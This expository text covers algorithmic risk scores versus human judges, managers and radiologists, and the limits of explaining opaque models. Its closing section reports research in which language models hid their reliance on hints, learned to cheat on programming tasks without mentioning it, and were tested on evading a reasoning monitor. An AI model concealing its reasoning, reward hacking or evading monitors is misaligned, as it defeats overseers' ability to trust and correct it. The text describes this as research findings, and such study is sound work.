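where $M_j$ is the share of the people she released who missed court or were arrested again, and $A_j$ is the same share under the algorithm. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different cut-off has a $\Delta_j$ of zero. A positive value means that she ranks defendants worse than the algorithm does.

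Court records contain $M_j$ but not $A_j$, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed. The researchers estimated $A_j$ using the court's rota, which gave judges on the same kind of shift similar defendants. For each score cut-off, they took everyone at or below it and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. Many judges had released nearly the whole group. The researchers extended the line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the group's misconduct rate if the court released everyone in it.

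Judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm, an increase of 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

Angelova and colleagues add that releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the defendants judges did release. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 incidents per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because judges released only 83% of defendants. The extra 1.5 incidents would have come from the 17 in every 100 who stayed in jail. On these figures, only about 9% of those 17 would have missed court or been arrested, a lower rate than among the people judges released. The 9% is uncertain, however, because the 14.7% estimate could be off by two points in either direction.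 At the top of that range, the 9% becomes about 20%.

The main finding holds up better. The share of judges who did worse was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It was at least 74% in every group they tested when they split defendants by race, age, education and charge. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published online in 2025.

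The algorithm that did better than most judges was a sum a clerk could do by hand. Replacing it with a machine-learned model like the one in the New York bail study would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points on average, so here too most of the improvement was possible without an opaque model.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The researchers found no significant link between a judge's performance and her experience, gender, race, politics or law degree. The exception was law enforcement, since former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

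Both groups of judges used the recorded facts in much the same way. The researchers used those facts to build a model of each group's decisions, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, and the two models performed almost equally well. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The part of the weaker judges' decisions that the model could not reproduce was mostly noise, as it had been for Goldberg's clinicians, but for the better judges that part contained something useful.

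The better judges' advantage probably didn't come from watching the defendant. Judges in this city usually made up their minds before the hearing, which was a video call of less than five minutes. They worked from a report that included several facts the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and any warning from the pretrial officer. Weaker judges were more likely than better ones to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports contained warnings, even though the warnings did predict misconduct.

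Weaker judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rates hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

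The better judges may have been skilled at more than predicting risk. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. Some defendants released by the better judges may have stayed out of trouble because of the treatment or supervision. The algorithm never recommended treatment, so any benefit from it would still have come from the judges.

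### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hiring managers interview applicants, so they see more of the person than those judges did. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to call-centre work or data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers overrule it. Turnover was a serious problem at these firms, where half the workers whose jobs had ended had stayed for 99 days or less. Hiring with the test increased the time workers stayed by about 25%.

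In the paper's model, a manager values an applicant at

$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b,$$

where $a$ is the applicant's worth to the firm and $b$ is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. The weight $k$ measures how far $b$ sways her. She will hire against the test more often if she has good private information about $a$, and also if $k$ is large. The number of exceptions therefore doesn't reveal which kind of manager she is. But if most exceptions came from good information, managers who made more of them would end up with better workers.

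Managers who made more exceptions to the algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed for about 6% less time, even when the applicants were similar. Firms also later hired some applicants whom a manager had initially passed over for someone with a red score. Those with green scores stayed 14% longer than the red-scored workers chosen ahead of them, and those with yellow scores stayed 12% longer. Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, but found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour.

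The data don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. They also caution that a manager's impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs or jobs that depend on teamwork.

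### Why a better second opinion may not help

The judges and managers might have done better if they had taken the algorithm more seriously, but an experiment with radiologists suggests that giving an algorithm too little weight is not the only problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Some readings came with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each reading by how closely it matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

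The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists' probabilities about 4% more accurate. Seeing the AI's predictions closed about 18% of the gap between their probabilities and the AI's, but it did not improve their average accuracy. They became more accurate when the AI gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

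Extra information can't make a person's decisions worse on average if she uses it correctly. Let $h$ stand for what the radiologist already knows and $a$ for the AI's output. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the patient is ill become

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{well}\mid h,a)} = \frac{P(\text{ill}\mid h)}{P(\text{well}\mid h)} \times \frac{P(a\mid \text{ill},h)}{P(a\mid \text{well},h)}.$$

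Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists made two errors with the last factor. The radiologists gave it too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also left $h$ out of it, treating the AI's output as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, reads the patient's history and puts the chance of illness at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI then returns an output that is three times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. If that output reflects only the shadow she has already considered, it adds no information, and she should stay at 10%. If she treats it as fresh evidence, her odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. If she gives it half weight, she multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 and still rises to 16%. Here, telling her to trust the AI more would increase her error.

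### Evidence from a hundred experiments

The disappointing result with radiologists is fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks.

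The results of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Someone who is right 55% of the time has little basis for judging which of the AI's answers to reject. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. A company that compared only its staff's accuracy with and without AI would call both experiments a success and would not notice that the AI did better alone on the reviews.

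The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems they tested are now old. The X-ray algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues used dates from 2019. A more accurate algorithm makes fewer errors, so experts would have to be better at finding them for their overrides to help. But newer systems can discuss a case with the expert, which most of these experiments did not test.

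### Deferring too much, and whether explanations help

People can also err by accepting recommendations they should reject. Automation bias means giving an algorithm's output too much weight compared with one's own information. The same person can show automation bias in one case and the opposite error, automation neglect, in the next, so a hospital can't fix both by raising or lowering its doctors' overall trust in the algorithm.

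Explaining an algorithm's result is meant to help experts tell good recommendations from bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to overdiagnose pneumonia in older patients, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations. With explanations, which should have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was too small to rule out chance.

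Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well combinations of people and AI performed. An explanation can help someone catch an error only if she can check it against something she knows. A highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the image the model relied on, but the doctor still has to decide whether the model interpreted it correctly. A points score is easier to check, because a judge can discount the points for any entry she knows to be misleading.

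### When a recommendation changes the blame

A recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information, although the studies so far treat it as information. Kentucky's bail judges already saw each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) when the legislature recommended in June 2011 that everyone at low or moderate risk be released without money bail. Before the law, judges had released only 32% of these defendants without money bail, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025).

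The economist Alex Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, where a score of 13 now brought a recommendation of leniency and a score of 14 did not. The rate of lenient decisions rose just below the line and stayed the same just above it. McKay puts the increase at 50%, while Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* puts it at 30–40% for marginal cases. Either increase is large, given that the risk scores had not changed.

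Albright interprets the law as changing who would be blamed for the more visible kind of mistake, which is releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. After the law, a judge who made that mistake could point to the legislature's recommendation. (Reviewers can also be blamed for decisions they don't really control.) How often experts follow an algorithm is therefore poor evidence of how much they trust its predictions. A court could also get judges to follow the algorithm more often without making them better at spotting its errors.

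### Losing the skill to disagree

Experts can correct an algorithm only as long as they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

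This fits the idea that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts search less carefully without them. But the study compared two periods and had no group of similar doctors who never used AI. Detection could have fallen anyway if the patients had changed or the doctors had become busier. The drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. The result is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but it is weak evidence for how much skill people lose in other kinds of work.

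A hospital might accept some loss of skill among its doctors if the AI is always available and finds more adenomas than they did. But the hospital would then be wrong to count the doctor as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

### Who should have the final say

Experts may also stop collecting the private information that justified keeping them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give the final say to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the person can learn something useful by making an effort, and she has less reason to try if the AI has the final say.

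Suppose a loan officer can visit an applicant's shop. The trip takes effort that she rates at 3, and she values it at 10 if it changes the decision. When she has the final say, 40% of visits change the decision, so a visit is worth 4 to her and she goes. If an algorithm decides and the bank acts on her findings only half as often, a visit is worth 2 and she doesn't go. The bank then loses facts that it could have put into the algorithm.

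The paper shows that an employer who needs this effort is more likely to give the person authority, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. This argument is strongest where the expert gathers the facts herself, as a doctor does when examining a patient. It is weaker for the mid-Atlantic bail judges, who read a report someone else had prepared.

### Four ways to divide the work

Full automation suits tasks in which the algorithm is clearly better and experts add little. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing defendants by points score alone, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. It would also lose what the better judges contribute. The researchers could estimate the risk posed by jailed defendants only because some judges released people whom others would have jailed. If one rule determined every decision, nobody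 would observe what the people jailed under it would have done, and an error about their risk could go unnoticed for years.

Routing sends each case to the algorithm or to a person. Agarwal and colleagues found that most of their cases were best left to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Many more cases would suit the combination if radiologists learned to use the predictions correctly. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's colleagues on the experiment, have called for such a division of labour, according to *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, in Radiology Business.

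A Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI, tried a version of this with more than 100,000 women. An AI sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk scans while two read the riskiest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that people and AI can do better together when someone designs and tests the division of work. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from assigning radiologists by risk, because they also saw the AI's marks on suspicious scans.

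A court could instead reserve overrides for experts with good records, since past performance partly predicts later performance. A bail judge whose earlier cases suggested that she was one percentage point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in her later ones. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too noisy to identify the better judges reliably. The researchers placed a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group could include someone who probably did worse. An employer that can't tell which of its experts are better could limit how often each may override the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such a cap is sometimes the best policy, though it would restrict good managers as well as bad ones.

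In a second reading, the expert records her judgement before she sees the algorithm's, and someone or something else combines the two. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI in the radiology experiment scored 0.85, and a simple formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's unaided reading scored 0.88. This is close to Meehl's proposal that the expert supply an observation and a fixed rule determine its weight. The gain is modest, and the hospital has to pay a radiologist to read every scan. But she would keep practising without help, and the decision would include her private information without her having to work out how much of it the AI's prediction already reflected.

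A person who reviews an algorithm's recommendation may introduce new errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly always asked the judge to be harsher.

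## How far an opaque model can be explained

When researchers gave hospital clinicians deliberately biased AI models, explanations barely helped the clinicians notice the bias. The explanations highlighted parts of an X-ray and were post-hoc, meaning that a second method produced them after the model gave its output. Whether a better explanation was possible depends on why the model was opaque and what the second method calculates.

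### Secrecy, training and complexity

In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and the judge cited its scores when he sent Loomis to prison for six years. As Chesterman recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software calculated the scores, because its maker treats the method as a trade secret.

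Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, most people's lack of training in reading computer code, and the size of some learned models, which are so large that even the people who built them can't follow how they turn inputs into outputs. Chesterman makes nearly the same distinctions and looks for a remedy for each. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and it can call an expert to explain code that the judge can't read. But if no expert can follow the calculation, people have to find a new kind of explanation, accept the decision without one, or keep machines from making it. His example of the third kind is AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain.

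Only complexity of this kind limits interpretability, since disclosure alone would not make the New York bail model readable. COMPAS is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its calculation is complicated. A vendor's not explaining a tool is therefore not evidence that the tool cannot be explained.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that, for such decisions, people should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A readable model can be a points score like the one many bail courts use, a short list of if–then rules, or a small decision tree. Such models usually have to be short because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

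An additive model can include more facts and still be readable, because it treats them one at a time:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k).$$

The builder can print each $f$ as a curve. A doctor can read off the age curve how much being 70 adds to a patient's score. An explainable boosting machine, one of the most accurate models of this type, learns the curves from data and can add terms for pairs of facts. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and its printed terms showed that it linked asthma to low risk, a misleading pattern that intensive treatment of asthma patients can create. The builders could delete that term and keep the rest.

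Rudin adds some practical advantages of readable models. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. With three entries it is 3%. A readable model also helps a judge who knows something that isn't in the data. If the crime was much worse than the formal charge, she can check whether the score already includes the seriousness of the crime. COMPAS does not include it, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

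Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that an interpretable model must always be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using some records from the 1890s, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. By interpreting the results, she found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Fixing these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

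More recent comparisons show that the loss of accuracy from using an explainable model varies a lot. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and rated prediction methods on them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on 10 datasets for every one on which it loses. In the ranking that *TabAbax* (2026) reports, the best opaque model has 1,957 points. XGBoost, a popular version of the boosted trees used in the bail study, has 1,336, an explainable boosting machine has 1,220, and a linear model has 949. The explainable boosting machine should therefore lose to XGBoost on about two datasets in three, and to the best opaque model on about 99 in 100.

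Rudin was writing about the models of 2018, and her claim holds up less well against the newest ones. But the benchmark's Elo ratings are based on how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that is always slightly better gets a very high rating. The benchmark also leaves out data whose patterns change over time, as they often do in courts and hospitals.

*XNNTab* (2025) shows how large the differences between models can be. It scores them on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one of its seven datasets, XGBoost scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression 0.358, but a decision tree scored 0.932. On a third, XGBoost scored 0.638 and the tree 0.448, and the only readable model that came close to XGBoost was the developers' own neural network, which they classify as interpretable.

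A builder who tries one readable model and finds it inaccurate hasn't shown that readable models fail on that task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On yes-or-no predictions it found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance about which method would do best. The builder therefore has to try several methods, and those designed to produce the shortest models took longer to train.

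For decisions about people, readable models often seem to lose little accuracy, as with the points score in the mid-Atlantic bail study. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that, on data from the lender Lending Club, a small readable model using a few facts performed comparably to an opaque one using the full set. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque ones.

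Some systems use readable rules for most cases and refer the rest elsewhere. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested one on historical data about kidneys from deceased donors. Readable rules settled 93.5% of the cases, and the average penalty for the system's errors was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. Whether rules that a surgeon can check justify that increase is a value judgement, but making it requires measuring both systems' errors.

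### What a post-hoc explanation can promise

If the readable model is much less accurate, or a vendor has already sold the opaque one, people turn to post-hoc explanations, such as a simple model that approximates the opaque one. Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if the simple model always matched the opaque one, a court could use it instead. A simple model that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is among them.

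Her argument works against explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but it doesn't rule out narrower statements about one output, such as "with $10,000 more income, the model would have approved this loan". Anyone with access to the model can check that statement by entering the new figure, and it can be true even if nobody understands the model. That still leaves open how much it tells the applicant.

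### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution splits a prediction into shares, one for each fact about the person. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes an early version meant to show how much each fact had contributed to an outcome such as a refused loan. The best-known version today uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

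Let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when it receives the applicant's own values for the facts in the set $S$ and a typical applicant's values for all the others. With $n$ facts in total, the share of fact $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all facts and $|S|$ is the number of facts in $S$. The bracket is the change in the prediction when the applicant's own value for $i$ replaces the typical one. The fraction in front averages that change over every order in which one could enter the facts.

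Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt, and gives a typical applicant a 0.2 risk of default. It gives one particular applicant a risk of 0.9. With her income and a typical debt the risk would be 0.3, and with her debt and a typical income it would be 0.5. Her income therefore adds 0.1 if we enter it before her debt and 0.4 if we enter it after. The average, 0.25, is income's share. Her debt adds 0.3 if it goes first and 0.6 if it goes second, so its share is 0.45. The two shares add up to 0.7, the gap between her risk and the typical one.

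She can't tell from these numbers what would change the decision. Subtracting the 0.25 for income from her 0.9 gives 0.65, but the model's actual prediction for her with a typical income is 0.5. The table compares this model, A, with a second model, B, that gives her the same prediction and the same shares.

| Facts taken from her file | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
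| Income only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Debt only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *Share of income* | *0.25* | *0.25* |
| *Share of debt* | *0.45* | *0.45* |

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.4. If she brought her debt down to the typical level, model A would estimate her risk at 0.30 and the bank would lend to her, but model B would estimate it at 0.45 and the bank would still refuse. The shares are identical for both models, so she can't learn from them whether reducing her debt would get her the loan.

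The shares don't show whether the decision was right either. They divide up 0.9 in the same way whether people like her default 90% or 10% of the time. They would also be the same if the debt in her file belonged to another woman with the same name, though a large share for debt might prompt her to check that entry.

The shares also depend on what replaces the missing facts. Some versions of the method fill them in from people who resemble the person being assessed in the facts already entered, which can give a share to something the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only earlier convictions and predicts a 0.6 risk for people with a conviction and 0.2 for everyone else. If half of one racial group and a quarter of another have convictions, the average prediction is 0.4 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. With groups of equal size, the overall average is 0.35, so entering a defendant's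 race first moves the prediction by 0.05 and gives race a share, although the model has no data on race.

Rudin thinks a similar confusion affected the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted its own formula to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that the tool was biased. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal record. Even if she is right, that doesn't settle whether the scores are fair, because a tool that ignores race can still treat racial groups very differently.

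Calculating the shares exactly gets harder as the number of facts grows, because 30 facts have over a billion subsets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that a shortcut gives exact shares quickly for models made of decision trees. But exact shares don't help the applicant in the table, whose shares were already exact.

LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a weighted sum to the results. This is policy capturing applied to a machine, except that the weighted sum describes the model only for cases similar to the original.

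### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017. In the usual version, a program searches for the altered case $x'$ that is closest to the real case $x$ but gets the other decision:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the decisions for } x' \text{ and } x \text{ differ},$$

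where $d$ measures the distance between two cases. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, list its attractions. It is cheap, it works without anyone having to look inside the model, and people with no training can understand a sentence such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher".

Usually many different changes would get an applicant the loan, so a sentence that names one of them can wrongly suggest that it was the only obstacle. Suppose a bank subtracts twice an applicant's debt from her income, both in thousands of dollars, and lends if the result is at least 20. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $15,000 scores 10. She would get the loan if she earned $10,000 more, but also if she owed $5,000 less, or if she earned $4,000 more and owed $3,000 less.

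Which explanation the applicant gets depends on how the programmer measures the size of a change. In dollars, paying off $5,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning $10,000 more. But if incomes typically differ by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, a programmer might measure each change against that spread. The rise in income is then half a typical difference and the fall in debt is a whole one, so the program selects the explanation about income. A bank could also choose the explanation that embarrasses it least. If the model would also have approved her at a different address or age, the bank can truthfully cite her income and leave out the rest.

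Counterfactuals are more useful for planning than the shares in the table, since they give a figure to aim at, but Huang and Grote call them an inefficient tool for detecting errors in the data or the computation. If the bank has recorded someone else's debt against her name, she may still be told to earn $10,000 more, and doing so would change the model's decision. She might spend two years raising her income when she only needed to correct one entry.

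### How explanations fail when researchers test them

Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, but some kinds barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image models with random numbers, layer by layer, until the models no longer recognised anything. A map that explained what a model had learned should have changed completely. Some kinds did, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. The researchers also trained models on images with randomly shuffled labels until the models had memorised more than 95% of them. Some of the resulting maps hardly differed from those of models trained on the correct labels. Such maps mostly trace the edges in the picture, and they can look convincing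 because people also look at edges.

A map that passes these tests can still leave out how the model used the highlighted parts of the image. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "husky" looks much the same as the map of the evidence for "flute".

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) ran six attribution methods on models for four kinds of data, including bail and credit records. They compared which facts each method ranked highest and whether it found that those facts raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed. Most of the data scientists the researchers interviewed had run into the problem at work but had no agreed way to resolve it, and some used the method they liked best. The methods calculate different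 things, so disagreement doesn't prove that all of them are wrong, but it could let a bank give a customer whichever explanation sounds best.

A single method can also be unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that tiny changes in a case can produce a very different explanation even though the prediction stays the same. It attributes this instability to approximating a complicated model with a simple one, and concludes that it can't be corrected. That may be true of LIME, but the claim is too broad, because exact Shapley values for a tree model involve no such approximation.

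Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can design a system to produce false explanations. LIME and SHAP both feed a model artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building a system that recognised artificial cases. For real defendants it predicted reoffending by race alone, and for artificial ones it used an irrelevant fact that the researchers had made up. LIME then ranked the made-up fact as the most important. SHAP was harder to fool, but its explanations could also hide the role of race. This attack takes deliberate effort, so it isn't evidence against explanations from an honest bank, but a court shouldn't accept an explanation as proof that a vendor is honest.

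Better software would not solve all of these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods, including SHAP, with two properties that sound desirable: the shares add up to the prediction (measured from a baseline), and the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their shares. They proved that if the model could be any member of a sufficiently varied family, such as neural networks, these shares can do no better than random guessing at showing how the prediction would respond to a change in one fact. Models A and B in the table are a small example, since they have the same shares but respond differently to a lower debt.

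The theorem concerns what an analyst can be sure of in the worst case. Many real models are smoother than the ones in the proof, and for those the shares may often point in the right direction. Bilodeau and colleagues also found a simple alternative for an analyst with a specific question. To find out whether a lower debt would bring approval, for example, she can run the model repeatedly with different debts.

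### Whether an individual decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the popular explanation methods cannot prove that a bank has misjudged an applicant, even if the explanation is accurate and the applicant's own sense of what is reasonable is correct.

They call a decision epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability for people with the applicant's recorded facts and from the bank's own threshold. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with an income of $40,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved her with $40,100. She objects that two people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank has made at least one mistake. But the mistake could be approving the person with $40,100, in which case the bank's decision to refuse her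 was correct.

Explanations from LIME prove even less. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval, which makes no sense. If LIME has described the model closely enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere near her case. But if the model puts her risk at 0.75 when it is really 0.70, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.4, she would be refused either way.

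The paper's third result concerns anchors, rules that nearly guarantee the model's decision in cases like hers, such as "rents a home and has changed jobs this year, so refuse". She may believe that her high salary is reason enough to approve a loan. If the rule and her belief apply to enough of the same people, the model must decide some of those cases wrongly, but again hers may not be one of them.

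Freiesleben and colleagues prove each of these results and give counterexamples in which the nearby error exists but the decision about the applicant is correct. Since almost every model makes errors somewhere, finding one nearby is only weak evidence that the decision about her was wrong. A strange explanation is still a good reason for her to start asking questions, but she needs something else to prove her case.

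An applicant refused by an opaque model could win a challenge with several kinds of evidence. She might prove that a fact in her file is false and that the model would have approved her with the true one. She might bring a new fact that settles the matter. Or she might show that equally good models give different decisions in her case. Builders make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but treat some people differently. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse her and 30 would approve her. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70% are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

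That figure describes a random pick and doesn't prove that this refusal was a mistake. But it shows that the outcome depended partly on chance, which she couldn't have learned from an attribution or a counterfactual from a single model.

### Reasons written by a language model

Unlike the other methods, a language model seems able to explain its answers in ordinary sentences. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reflects what produced the answer, researchers change a detail that should not affect the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

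In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models worked examples before each multiple-choice question. When the right answer to every example was option A, the models chose A more often on the real question and got more answers wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other grounds for the wrong option. In another test, without worked examples, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points.

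Newer models trained to reason at length did better, but not by enough to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each question with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

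These tests may make written reasoning look less informative than it is, because a model can take an answer from a hint in one step without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested harder tasks, which the models could not do without working through them in text, and found that the models struggled to evade a monitor that read the text. This suggests that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, and least informative when a single fact could sway the answer directly, as a defendant who suspects bias may fear their name did.

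Developers use "monitorability" to mean how easily a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training can reduce it. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A hospital or court that reads a model's reasoning as a safeguard would therefore have to retest that safeguard with every new version.

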